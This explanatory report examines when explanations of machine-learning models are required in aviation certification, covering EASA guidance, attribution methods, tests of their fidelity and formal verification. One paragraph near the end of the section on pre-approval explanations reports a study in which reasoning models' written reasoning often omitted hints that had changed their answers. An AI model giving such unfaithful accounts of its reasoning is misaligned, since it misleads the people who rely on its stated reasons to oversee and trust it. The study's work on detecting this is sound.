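# When explanations of machine-learning systems must be available in aviation and other safety-critical settings

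## Who needs an explanation of a model, and when

Explainability is the capability to give people usable information about how a machine-learning model produces its results. It has become a regulatory matter in aviation, medicine and other fields where a wrong result can injure someone and an authority must approve a new system before it enters service. Engineers used to write the software in such systems rule by rule, but increasingly they train a model on data instead, and nobody can tell from the code why the model behaves as it does. This raises the question of whether somebody must explain a model's output while a person is relying on it, or whether it is enough that engineers explained the model once, when the authority approved it.

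There are good reasons to explain a model only once, before approval. Pilots fly every day with autopilots whose control laws they could not write down, and they rely on specialists who examined those laws beforehand. But approval concerns a model's behaviour over many cases, while the person using it has to deal with one. Suppose tests show that 98 of every 100 warnings from a system are correct. An authority might well accept that, but a person who receives a warning still cannot tell whether it is one of the correct ones. An explanation at that moment is useful if it helps the person judge whether the warning is correct, and if there is time to take it in.

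### One warning, four audiences

An assistant for air traffic controllers might warn them of conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft predicted to come closer together than the rules allow. For example, one aircraft is climbing while another cruises across its path. A model trained on past flights predicts that the first will climb slowly enough to bring the two into conflict, so the assistant flags the pair.

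The certifier is the authority, or a body acting for it, that decides whether the system may enter service. Months or years before the controller sees a warning, the certifier asks whether the assistant finds conflicts at the required rate in all the traffic it will handle, what data the developer trained it on, and where its performance falls off. The controller wants to know which two aircraft are in conflict, how soon, and how far to believe the warning, and may have a minute or less. It would help the controller to read "This aircraft is climbing unusually slowly for its type", but not to see a picture of the network's internal activity. The engineer who maintains the assistant looks for patterns over weeks, such as false warnings that cluster around one aircraft type or summer traffic that no longer resembles the training data. If the two aircraft do come too close, an investigator will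 want the exact order of inputs and outputs, along with what the controller saw and did. Designers have to plan for this early, because the recording must be set up before the flight.

This division into four audiences follows the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs in the European Union and drafts its aviation safety rules. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, EASA lists the people who develop a system, those who approve it, those who work with it and those who analyse afterwards what it did. The last group includes maintenance staff as well as investigators. The list does not include passengers. EASA calls the pilot or controller the "end user". "Operator" is a shorter term that also covers clinicians, though aviation law mostly uses it for airlines.

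EASA groups the explanations these four audiences need into two kinds. Operational explanations are for the operator and describe how the system reached its result, in terms that suit the job. Development explanations are more technical and are for engineers, certifiers and investigators. EASA defines both in nearly the same words, as understandable, reliable and relevant information at a suitable level of detail, but only the operational definition adds "with appropriate timing". The difference may be an accident of drafting, but it fits the case above, where the controller is the only one of the four who could receive a correct explanation too late to use it.

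### What a certifier can trace, and what it cannot

Certification is the certifier's formal finding that a design meets the requirements that apply to it. For conventional avionics software, engineers split each requirement for the whole system (such as "warn when two aircraft will pass less than five nautical miles and less than 1,000 feet apart") into requirements for each piece of software, then split those again until each line of code exists because some requirement calls for it. A reviewer can trace any line back to the reason for it. Nobody assigns a failure probability to the code itself. EASA explains that the usual view is that recognised development methods, if engineers follow them throughout, make a dangerous error unlikely enough.

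A trained model breaks this chain in the middle. Such a model is a mathematical function f(x; θ), where x is the input (positions, speeds, aircraft type, wind) and θ is a long list of numbers, the parameters, often millions of them. In supervised learning, the kind that Issue 02 mainly covers, the developer collects n past examples, each an input xᵢ with its right answer yᵢ, here perhaps the climb rate that the aircraft really flew. A cost function L measures how far the model's answer falls from the right one, and the training algorithm adjusts θ to make the average cost as small as it can:

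(1/n) Σ L( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

The code that combines inputs with parameters is short and traces to a requirement. But the parameters, θ, determine the model's behaviour, and no single number in θ corresponds to the five-mile rule or to anything else in the requirements.

Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, calls the requirement-driven framework unsuitable for certifying AI-based systems. EASA takes a milder position in Issue 02, where requirements still apply to the system as a whole and only the layers of the design that rely on learning need new methods. EASA's position seems right, because an authority can still require the assistant to catch a given share of conflicts and test whether it does.

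For the layers that rely on learning, EASA proposes learning assurance. This is planned evidence that the developer found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs as required, works on data that was not used to develop it, and is robust. The evidence is meaningful only for a declared range of conditions, called the operational design domain. For the conflict assistant, that might cover altitudes, aircraft types, traffic densities and weather. The domain must also describe how these values combine and how often they occur, because a model can fail on a rare combination of individually ordinary values. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) tested a procedure for defining the domain on PYCASX, an airborne collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks for compression, and obtained a more detailed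 domain than others had defined for the same use.

Learning assurance and the design domain both concern the model as a whole. They can show that the assistant is right often enough within its declared conditions, but they do not explain individual warnings. Explanations of a model can be global or local. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across its inputs. For example, predicted climb rates might fall as the air gets warmer and hardly depend on the airline. A local explanation gives the reasons for one output, such as a warning that appeared mainly because the aircraft is heavy and the day is hot.

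Global and local explanations differ in what they explain, while operational and development explanations differ in who they are for, so the two distinctions overlap only in part. EASA aims global explanations at the people involved in development and later analysis, while local ones can serve everybody because they can be simple enough for someone with no training in machine learning. But even a clear, plausible local explanation can be wrong about what the model computed. In the minute available, a controller cannot check the explanation's fidelity, which is how closely it matches that computation.

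### The levels, and what the operator gets at each

In EASA's scheme, the explanation an operator is entitled to depends on how much authority the system has. The agency expects that as systems take over more of the work, operators will lose awareness of the logic behind automatic decisions, and that explanations will have to make up for some of that loss. The table gives the levels, examples and expectations from Issue 02. The detailed guidance in Issue 02 stops at Level 2, so the Level 3 rows are forecasts.

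| Level | What the system does | Operator's authority | Example | Operational explanation expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full | Enhanced display of nearby traffic in the cockpit | Nothing beyond what existing systems offer |
| 1B, assistance | Helps to choose between options | Full | Assistant that proposes the best diversion | Enough to support a decision that a human still makes |
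| 2A, cooperation | Acts within a fixed division of tasks | Full | Automatic configuration of the aircraft for approach | Enough to cooperate, weighed against the effort of taking it in |
| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts, with tasks reallocated as work goes on | Partial | Virtual co-pilot beside a single pilot | Enough to negotiate and argue towards a shared goal, with the same trade-off |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts alone unless a human steps in | Limited, after an alert | One person on the ground who manages several drones | Enough to decide whether to override |
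| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts alone | None | Fully autonomous flight or control of an airspace sector | None, because there is no operator |

In Issue 02, EASA intends operators to have explanations during use from level 1B to 3A, and engineers, certifiers and investigators to have development explanations at every level from 1 to 3. The depth of the development explanations depends mainly on how serious a failure would be. The system's authority grows all the way down the table, but the explanation the operator can expect grows only as far as the middle and is gone by 3B, where no operator remains to receive it.

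The conflict assistant shows that the need for explanations can depend on how a tool is classified. EASA gives a tool that analyses climb profiles for conflicts as an example of Level 1A, and conflict detection and resolution, where the system also carries out a solution, as an example of 2A. Both could use the same trained model. The controller should get explanations at 2A, but EASA sees no need for any special provision at 1A because it expects that work with the tool will not differ fundamentally from work with present equipment. That argument concerns the display and the procedures, not the opacity of the model. A controller who gets a puzzling warning has as much reason to wonder about it at 1A as at 2A.

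EASA would presumably reply that existing human-factors rules already cover what a 1A system must show. That is a good reply for the flight decks of large aeroplanes, where the certification specification CS 25.1302 deals with exactly this, but a weak one for air traffic control. EASA notes in Issue 02 that the European regulation on air traffic services does not require human factors to be built into the design of equipment, and it refers developers to existing guidance material instead. As a result, neither the old rules nor the new guidance calls for a Level 1A conflict-warning tool to give the controller an explanation.

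Developers cannot easily get a lower level by understating what a system can do. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt, and a system keeps one fixed level based on the most it can do, even if it usually does less. Some companies offer explanations as a selling point anyway. Kairós Aeroespacial, a finalist in a competition at EASA's conference on AI in September 2026, has a cockpit system called FOR-DEC AI that helps crews compare options, which would seem to put it at 1B. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026), the company intends the software to make its reasoning traceable to the crew. This design aim is little evidence that crews would make better decisions with the software.

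### Which European texts bind anyone

EASA publishes concept papers announcing what it expects to ask for, and is also working on formal rulemaking to turn those expectations into requirements. Issue 02 is a concept paper. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) dates it to March 2024 and its successor, Proposed Issue 03, to 3 June 2026. EASA took comments on Proposed Issue 03 until 12 August (EASA, 2026), and its document page still listed the paper as "proposed" on 5 December 2026.

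Proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance to Level 3, to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and to symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from an explicit store of knowledge. It also adds a Level 0 for systems that gather and analyse information with no direct contact with an operator and no link to a decision. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a secondary account of the opening chapters, the two kinds of explanation remain with little change of substance, and the technical one's name has been shortened to "development explainability". EASA also describes the operational design domain as a "proxy" for traceability, because an engineer who cannot trace an output to a rule can at least show that it arose inside the declared conditions.

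The larger change is at Level 3, where EASA adds two forms of oversight, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*. In remote oversight, a person steps in only after an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent technical system replaces the watching human. If delegated oversight lasts, a machine would fill the empty cell at 3B in the table. It would need timely information about the model's behaviour, though hardly an explanation in the sense that a controller needs one.

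EASA published its first rulemaking draft, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA presents as a response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation, but the comment period ran until March 2026. According to AVweb, EASA had not yet responded to the comments in September. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that a second NPA, still to come, is meant to link the general framework to existing aviation regulations. EASA's terms of reference for the task list these regulations, which include those on aircrew, controller licensing, air traffic services and aerodromes.

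None of these texts binds anyone by itself. EASA states in Issue 02 that the paper is not definitive guidance, and the NPA remains a draft. The AI Act has only limited direct application in civil aviation, where it relies on sector rules, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains. However, EASA says that it may apply the concept paper to a particular certification through a Certification Review Item, a document that settles how one applicant must handle one issue. The UK CAA has used a similar tool, the special condition, which adds requirements where existing ones are inadequate. Its *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* draws on EASA's framework and states that the current specifications for small aeroplanes are inadequate for machine learning.

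An air traffic service provider that wanted to introduce the conflict assistant today would therefore need its authority's approval for the change under the existing air traffic regulation. The provider and that authority would settle between them whether the controller got any explanation of a warning.

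## Explanations examined before approval

A certifier can spend months examining a model before anyone relies on it, while an air traffic controller has little time to act on a conflict warning. The certifier can also ask the developer for any plot or table and bring in people who can interpret them. If explanations of a model are useful to anyone, they should be useful to a certifier.

One example is a runway detector, a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image and passes its position to the system that guides the landing. Even if it succeeds on 9,990 of 10,000 test images, the certifier may want to know whether it relies on the runway itself or on something that often accompanies runways, such as approach lights. A detector that relies on the lights could do just as well in the tests and then fail at an aerodrome without them. The certifier may also want to understand the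 ten misses. If all ten images show wet asphalt under a low sun, it can forbid use in those conditions or ask for more training data, but if they have nothing in common, it can do little except treat the misses as a failure rate.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, describes a small classifier that used the snow in the background to tell wolves from dogs. It also describes an aircraft detector that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. The detector's training images included the Robinson R66, whose rotor sits on a part shaped rather like a cone. The mistake was obvious without an explanation, but knowing its likely cause is more useful to an engineer than knowing about the single error, because other cone-shaped objects would probably be misidentified too.

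### What EASA asks the applicant to provide

In Issue 02, EASA sets three objectives on explanations for the applicant, the company seeking approval. Under EXP-01, the applicant lists everyone other than the operator who needs an explanation at any stage of the system's life, with their roles, responsibilities and assumed expertise. For the runway detector, the list might include the engineers who collect the images, the aircraft manufacturer's safety team, the certifier's specialists and accident investigators. Under EXP-02, the applicant states why each of them needs the explanation. Under EXP-03, it identifies and documents the methods that will meet those needs by explaining the model as a whole, single outputs, or both.

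EASA expects the needs under EXP-02 to cover at least three goals:

- "Strengthening the input-output link". EASA does not spell this out, but presumably it means showing which features of the image lead to which answers. That would replace some of the traceability that disappears when a developer trains a model instead of writing rules.
- Detection of residual bias, either in the model as trained or in the version that runs on the aircraft. For example, if most of the training runways were 45 metres wide, the detector might consistently misjudge the distance to narrow ones.
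- Absence of unintended behaviours. This is much the hardest, because it is a claim about every image the detector could ever receive, including all those that nobody has examined.

These objectives supplement learning assurance and cannot replace it. EASA considers explainability impractical without prior confidence in the model's performance. It also concedes that the learning-assurance process may not make the inner design of a complex model, especially a neural network, transparent enough.

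The three objectives, EXP-01 to EXP-03, do not state how good an explanation for engineers and certifiers has to be, and they set no test of its fidelity. EASA does list validity among the attributes of an operational explanation. For methods, it refers to the CoDANN II report, but it calls that material illustrative and expects research and standards to produce something better.

### How the main methods work

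Let x be the image, a list of pixel values x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and let f(x) be the detector's score, between 0 and 1, for "there is a runway here". Most of the methods below give local explanations, because they divide the credit for one score among parts of one image. Some can be too slow to use in flight, but computing time hardly matters to a certifier.

The simplest kind of saliency map shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel. An engineer runs the image through the network and computes

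wᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

for every pixel, with the same procedure that training uses to adjust the parameters. The map shows pixels with a large |wᵢ| as bright. If the bright areas cover the painted markings and the runway edges, the certifier has some reassurance. If they cover the car park, there is a problem to look into. The weakness is that a derivative describes only tiny changes. When the detector is already almost certain of the runway, a small change to any pixel hardly moves the score, so even the markings that matter most can come out dark. A cruder version avoids this by sliding a plain rectangle across the image and recording how far the score falls at each position.

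Integrated gradients also deal with the flat slope. The engineer picks a baseline image x′, often all black, blends it gradually into the real image, and adds up the slopes along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real image). The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. If the detector scores the photograph at 0.95 and the black image at 0.05, the pixel attributions add up to exactly 0.90, which anyone can check. But the attributions depend on the baseline. A pixel with the same value in both images gets an attribution of zero, however the network uses it. With a black baseline, the unlit asphalt of a runway at night would get almost no attribution, even if the detector depended on that dark strip between the lights.

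A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which looks for the simple model g that minimises

E(g) = L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

L measures how poorly g approximates f, π gives more weight to inputs close to the one being explained, and Ω penalizes complexity. For the runway image, an engineer might divide the picture into 60 patches, make 1,000 copies with random patches greyed out, run the detector on all of them, and fit a linear formula that predicts the score from which patches remain visible. If the formula may use only a few patches, the result is a short list, perhaps the threshold markings, the left edge and a hangar. The certifier would then ask why the hangar is on the list. Cima and colleagues call the choice of neighbourhood delicate, since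 changes to single pixels would be too small to show anything. No camera produces images with grey patches, so the formula partly describes how the detector responds to pictures it will never receive.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its members. The members here are parts of the image. Let v(S) be the score when only the parts in the set S are visible. The credit for part i is its average contribution over all the orders in which the n parts could be added:

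φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. Suppose there are only two parts, the markings and the lights. The score is 0.1 with neither visible, 0.5 with the markings alone, 0.3 with the lights alone and 0.9 with both. The markings add 0.4 if they come first and 0.6 if they come second, so they get 0.5. The lights add 0.2 or 0.4 and get 0.3. Together that makes 0.8, which is again the whole difference between the full image and the empty one. For a certifier, the interesting number is the 0.3, a warning that the detector may do worse at unlit aerodromes. With 60 patches there are more than 10¹⁸ sets to try, so in practice engineers use approximations, of which SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is the usual one. They must also decide what an "absent" part looks like, which brings back the problem of the grey patches.

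Activation maximisation is different because it concerns the model as a whole. Instead of asking what mattered in a given image, the engineer asks which image would produce the strongest response:

x* = argmax [ g(x) − R(x) ]

Here g is the output or internal unit of interest, and R is a penalty on unnatural patterns. The search starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise g. If the resulting "runway" images contained a pair of bright parallel lines and little else, the certifier would know to ask for tests on motorways and canals.

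This method can easily mislead. The search has no single answer, and different settings produce quite different images. Cima and colleagues note that papers usually show the ones easiest to interpret. In one of their examples, the image meant to represent pure background contained a small object resembling a helicopter, because parts of the picture outside the selected region also influenced the search. A safer, related method selects the real images in the data set that produce the strongest response, but Cima and colleagues point out that ordinary testing should already have caught any errors it reveals.

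### Whether an explanation counts as evidence

All these methods produce explanations, but a certifier needs to know whether those explanations are true of the model. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) found that no concrete methods existed for showing that an explanation of a machine-learning model is correct. The finding carries some weight because the contributors came from companies that would benefit from such methods, including Airbus, Thales, Safran, Renault and the French railway SNCF. Delseny and colleagues suggested rebuilding a causal model of what the network does or attaching a measure of confidence to each explanation, but left open how far certification needs explanations at all.

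By then there was already good reason for doubt. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had tested whether the maps depend on the model they are meant to explain. In one experiment, they replaced a trained image classifier's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects the learning should change beyond recognition. In another, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, though it did no better than chance on new images. A map that reflects what this network learned should look different from the map for a network trained on correct labels.

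Some popular methods failed the checks. According to the summary by Cima and colleagues, plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which maps the regions that matter to a late layer of the network, passed, but guided backpropagation, a variant that keeps only the positive signals and so produces crisper pictures, did not. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, an untrained filter that outlines objects, and found some of them strikingly similar. This is a particular concern for anyone certifying a runway detector, because a runway consists largely of long straight edges. A method that merely traced edges would produce a convincing picture of a detector that "uses the runway", even if the detector used something else.

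Failing these checks can rule a method out, but passing them does not show that the method is reliable. For example, random noise generated afresh for every set of parameters would pass the randomisation test.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, went further and proved that some methods cannot answer some questions. Their result covers methods that are complete, in the sense above, and linear, which means that the attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both. Suppose someone uses the attributions to decide between two hypotheses about how the model responds to changes near a given input. Then for any rule of decision, and any reasonably flexible class of models, the worst-case rates satisfy

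(true positive rate) + (true negative rate) ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves the same.

An example with a single feature, the brightness of the image, shows why. Suppose two detectors both score 0.1 in the dark and 0.9 at the actual brightness, but the first detector's score is still rising at that point, while the second's has just peaked and will fall sharply as brightness increases further. Completeness requires the same attribution for both, 0.8. That attribution doesn't show how either detector would respond if the sun came out, which is what the certifier wants to know. To find out, an engineer can brighten the image a little and run the detector again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such direct repeated evaluation once somebody has stated the question precisely.

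Attributions may still be useful, because the theorem concerns the worst case over a class of models, and a trained runway detector may be nowhere near it. The theorem also doesn't cover plain gradients, which are not complete and do describe the response to very small changes. But a certifier who accepts an attribution as evidence must assume that the model is not one of the bad cases, and the attribution itself doesn't support that assumption.

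Other researchers measure fidelity by deletion. If an explanation correctly identifies the pixels that matter, removing them should reduce the model's performance more than removing others. But an image with missing pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so performance may fall for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore retrained the network on the altered images before measuring. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, the retrained network still classified about 63% of test images correctly, against about 77% for unaltered images. Several widely used methods did no better than random choice at identifying the pixels that mattered. However, retraining means that engineers test a different network from the one that needs explaining.

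*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes the network on randomly masked inputs, without reference to any explanation, and then limits how much is deleted in testing so that the test inputs stay close to those the network was trained on. Zheng and colleagues checked the measure by degrading explanation methods by known amounts and testing whether it ranked the degraded versions in the right order. It did so better than earlier measures on images, text and time series. This is useful to a certifier because it gives an applicant a reason for preferring one explanation method to another, but it doesn't show that the better method's explanation of a particular runway image is correct.

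Researchers have partly closed the gap that Delseny and colleagues described. They have become much better at catching bad explanations and ranking explanation methods, but they have no accepted way to establish that a given explanation is right. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, are enthusiastic about explanations in engineering and certification, but they too warn that explanations can be illusory and need rigorous validation, with measures of faithfulness and stability.

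Explanations serve some of EASA's three goals better than others. They are well suited to the search for residual bias, because a true alarm may prevent an accident and a false one takes only some engineering time. Cima and colleagues recommend them as an extra way to notice that the developer has misjudged the conditions of use. The engineer assumes that the model uses its data in a way that does not match those conditions, then tries to gather enough evidence to reject that assumption. Explanations can also help with the input-output link, provided the engineer follows up a suspicious map with a direct test, such as covering the hangar in the image and checking whether the model still detects the runway. They cannot show the absence of unintended behaviour. A hundred sensible maps show only that nobody noticed anything wrong on those hundred images, and people tend to see what they hope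 to see in a map.

Language models can write out their reasons in ordinary prose, but these explanations can leave out what influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put hints about the answer in test questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Those models are old by now, and later ones may do better or worse. But written reasoning is still an output of the model, and its fluency is not evidence that it accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

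### Approving a model without explaining it

If explanations are such weak evidence, a certifier might do better to ignore them and rely on performance. The most obvious way is to test the model on many cases and calculate what the results imply. If a detector makes no error on n independent test images, the failure rate p that would still have a 5% chance of producing such a clean record satisfies

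(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If the network processes 10,000 images and never fails, the certifier can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.03% without knowing how the network works.

The first of two difficulties with this is the amount of testing it would take. For failures that could destroy a large aeroplane, the usual target is a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, and the same formula would require three billion hours without a failure. No test programme can do that, so designers do not leave such a function to the network alone. They compare the detector's runway position with another source, or have the system discard positions that jump from one image to the next. Delseny and colleagues recommend such monitoring and redundancy around the model to compensate for data that nobody can prove complete.

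The second difficulty is that the images must be independent. Successive images from one approach are nearly identical, so 10,000 images from 50 landings are closer to 50 independent tests than to 10,000. The images must also be a fair sample of the conditions in which the detector will work. According to Delseny and colleagues, nobody can guarantee this in advance for images, although it is possible to detect some unrepresentative samples.

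Explanations are most valuable before approval. In a familiar story, a system for detecting tanks supposedly learned to tell day from night, because all the pictures with tanks were taken at one time of day. Cima and colleagues, who treat the story as folklore, observe that proper data requirements would have prevented the error without any explanation, since the developer only has to make sure that tanks appear equally often at all hours. This is correct, but it works only for conditions that somebody thought to list, and hardly anyone would have listed "objects shaped like the rotor mast of an R66". An explanation can reveal a condition missing from the list, which a statistical bound cannot do because it is calculated on the assumption that the list is complete.

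Formal proof can avoid sampling. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined 45 small neural networks designed to replace the large lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 internal units in six layers and takes five numbers as input: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for a weak or strong turn to either side, and the lowest score determines the advice.

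One requirement was that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and closing. The researchers turned this into ranges for the five inputs: the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead and flying in nearly the opposite direction, and both aircraft are fast. They had a program search for a counterexample, meaning any point inside those ranges where "clear of conflict" gets the lowest score and so becomes the network's advice.

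The search can be exhaustive because each internal unit computes max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs, so it either outputs zero or passes z on unchanged. Once the program fixes which of these each unit does, the network becomes a linear function, and standard algebra can decide whether a counterexample exists. There are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try one by one, so the program leaves most units undecided for as long as it can and eliminates large groups of combinations together. The program proved that no counterexample exists for any of the 42 networks on which the researchers checked this requirement. For a different requirement, it found an input on which one of the networks gives the wrong advice.

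A proof that a network never shows a particular unintended behaviour within a region of inputs is much stronger evidence than any saliency map, because it covers every input in that region. But it doesn't explain why the network gives the advice it gives.

The approach does not transfer well to the runway detector. "An aircraft is straight ahead and closing" is a statement about five numbers, but nobody can write "this image contains a runway" as a condition on a million pixels. An engineer can try to prove local robustness, which Delseny and colleagues define roughly as the answer staying the same for every image x′ with ‖x − x′‖ < δ. Such a proof shows that small disturbances do not change the output, but not that the output was right, and somebody still has to choose a δ that corresponds to real haze or a real smear on the lens. A proof about a network also has to hold on the aircraft's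 computer, where rounding and compression can alter the results slightly.

The remaining option is to limit how the detector is used. A certifier can restrict it to daylight, to certain aerodromes, or to approaches where the crew can see the runway anyway. In Issue 02, EASA asks for the system to monitor whether the range and distribution of its inputs stay within the operational design domain, and whether its outputs stay within the expected performance and confidence. Such limits allow a certifier to approve a model they only partly understand, as long as the monitor can detect the conditions that matter.

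### The dispute over unexplained models

The best-known defence of this approach comes from medicine. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that they still use lithium without fully understanding its effect. He adds that plausible theories have led doctors to use harmful treatments. He concludes that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, demonstrated accuracy should count for more than an explanation. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, reach a similar conclusion because they find current explanation methods weak. A heat map on a chest X-ray can show which region mattered to the model, but the doctor has to guess which feature of that region mattered, and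 tends to guess a sensible one. They prefer thorough validation of the model, including on data from other hospitals.

Cima and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can give a global explanation of a human brain, yet aviation trusts pilots because of their training and record. They even claim that learning assurance is itself a global explanation, and a stronger one than exists for complex human decisions. This stretches the word "explanation" too far, because knowing how a developer chose the data and how often the model errs is a good reason to trust the model but doesn't explain what the model does with an image. They also concede that humans can generally cope with situations outside their training, or at least explain their thinking, which is a large part of why people accept pilots without a global explanation.

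Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user cannot tell where. In one of her examples, the saliency maps supporting "husky" and "flute" for a picture of a husky look almost the same. She recommends building models that people can follow from the start, such as short lists of rules. She regards the belief that such models are less accurate as largely a myth for data with meaningful variables.

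The main question is whether an interpretable model can perform well enough. Cima and colleagues exclude such models from their survey because they assume that interpretable models could not reach the required performance in the applications they consider. This is probably true for runway images. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, name perception in poor visibility as one of the problems that conventional engineering cannot readily solve. A short list of rules over raw pixels would perform much worse than an opaque model.

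This is much less obviously true of the conflict assistant described earlier, whose inputs are speeds, weights, aircraft types and temperatures. On such data, small decision trees and linear models often come close to neural networks in accuracy, so a certifier could reasonably ask the applicant to build one of these simpler models and report the difference. If it predicts climb rates almost as well, there seems to be little reason to approve the opaque model. If it is clearly less accurate, the applicant has a good argument for the network, and London's reasoning applies.

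London's analogy also supports only limited approval. A regulator approves a drug for the kind of patient who took part in the trials, without assuming that the results carry over to everyone else. The equivalent for a runway detector is approval for the aerodromes and weather that the tests covered. A company that wants to sell the detector for every runway in the world needs a reason to believe that it will work on runways where it hasn't been tested. More tests would provide that reason, and a well-supported account of what the detector relies on might too.

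### What the standards say so far

Neither American nor European authorities have settled how much weight an explanation carries as evidence. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles and future work, such as treating models fixed before use separately from those that keep learning. The agency intends to rely on industry consensus standards. Because the roadmap is a plan, applicants cannot comply with it. EASA told Asia-Pacific authorities in September 2026 that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context, which leaves the matter to be judged case by case.

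Both authorities are waiting for ARP6983/ED-324, a standard for developing and assuring aeronautical systems that use machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE, which publish much of the guidance that aircraft makers follow, have been preparing it since 2019 through a joint committee of industry, authorities and universities. They released a draft for comment in August 2025, with replies due by mid-September, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). In slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, while the working group's page at EUROCAE has given a target of 31 December 2026. There is no sign that the final text has been published. For now, an applicant who submits saliency maps under EXP-03 has to propose its own test of their fidelity, and Issue 02 gives the certifier no threshold for judging the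 results.

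## When an operator gets an explanation during use

EASA asks more of explanations for operators than of those for engineers. Eight objectives in Issue 02, EXP-10 to EXP-17, cover the content, level of detail, timing and validity of explanations for operators. They apply from Level 1B upwards, so an air traffic controller would benefit from them if the conflict assistant proposed a remedy, such as a turn for one aircraft, as well as flagging the two aircraft.

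### What the explanation should contain

Under EXP-10, the applicant describes the need for an explanation of each output that matters to the operator's task. A proposed turn probably needs one, while the time left until the aircraft pass each other probably doesn't. Under EXP-11, explanations must be clear and unambiguous, which means the operator perceives them correctly, understands them in the context of the task and can act on them.

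EXP-12 concerns relevance. An explanation is relevant if the operator can use it to assess whether the system's decision or action is appropriate. EASA suggests six things it could include:

- the goal of the decision or action
- the assumptions and context behind the model's training
- the logic of the reasoning, or its steps and the weight of each factor
- the features of the situation that the system took into account
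- any trade-off between operational needs, cost and risk
- the sources of the data, because two pilots who rely on different weather sources may disagree without knowing why

No controller could read all six in a minute, but one can be enough. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes evaluation sessions in which controllers watched two automated agents, Hawk and Falcon, manage a simulated sector. A display showed which other aircraft each agent treated as relevant. In one case, Hawk treated a faster aircraft behind a slower one as a risk, although the gap was closing at only 12 knots. At that rate it takes five minutes to close one nautical mile, and the controllers concluded that Hawk was too cautious. EXP-12 is meant to support this kind of judgement, but these controllers were observers who could think aloud and had no traffic of their own to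 manage.

Under EXP-13, the applicant sets the level of detail in an explanation to suit the task, the situation, the operator's expertise and the general trust in the system. A novice may need more detail than an expert. Under EXP-14, operators should be able to change the level of detail if the system allows customisation. EASA also mentions a default level set by the designer, and automatic adjustment within limits fixed in the design. With automatic adjustment, a controller might see the shortened version only in heavy traffic, and so have to read an unfamiliar display when they are busy.

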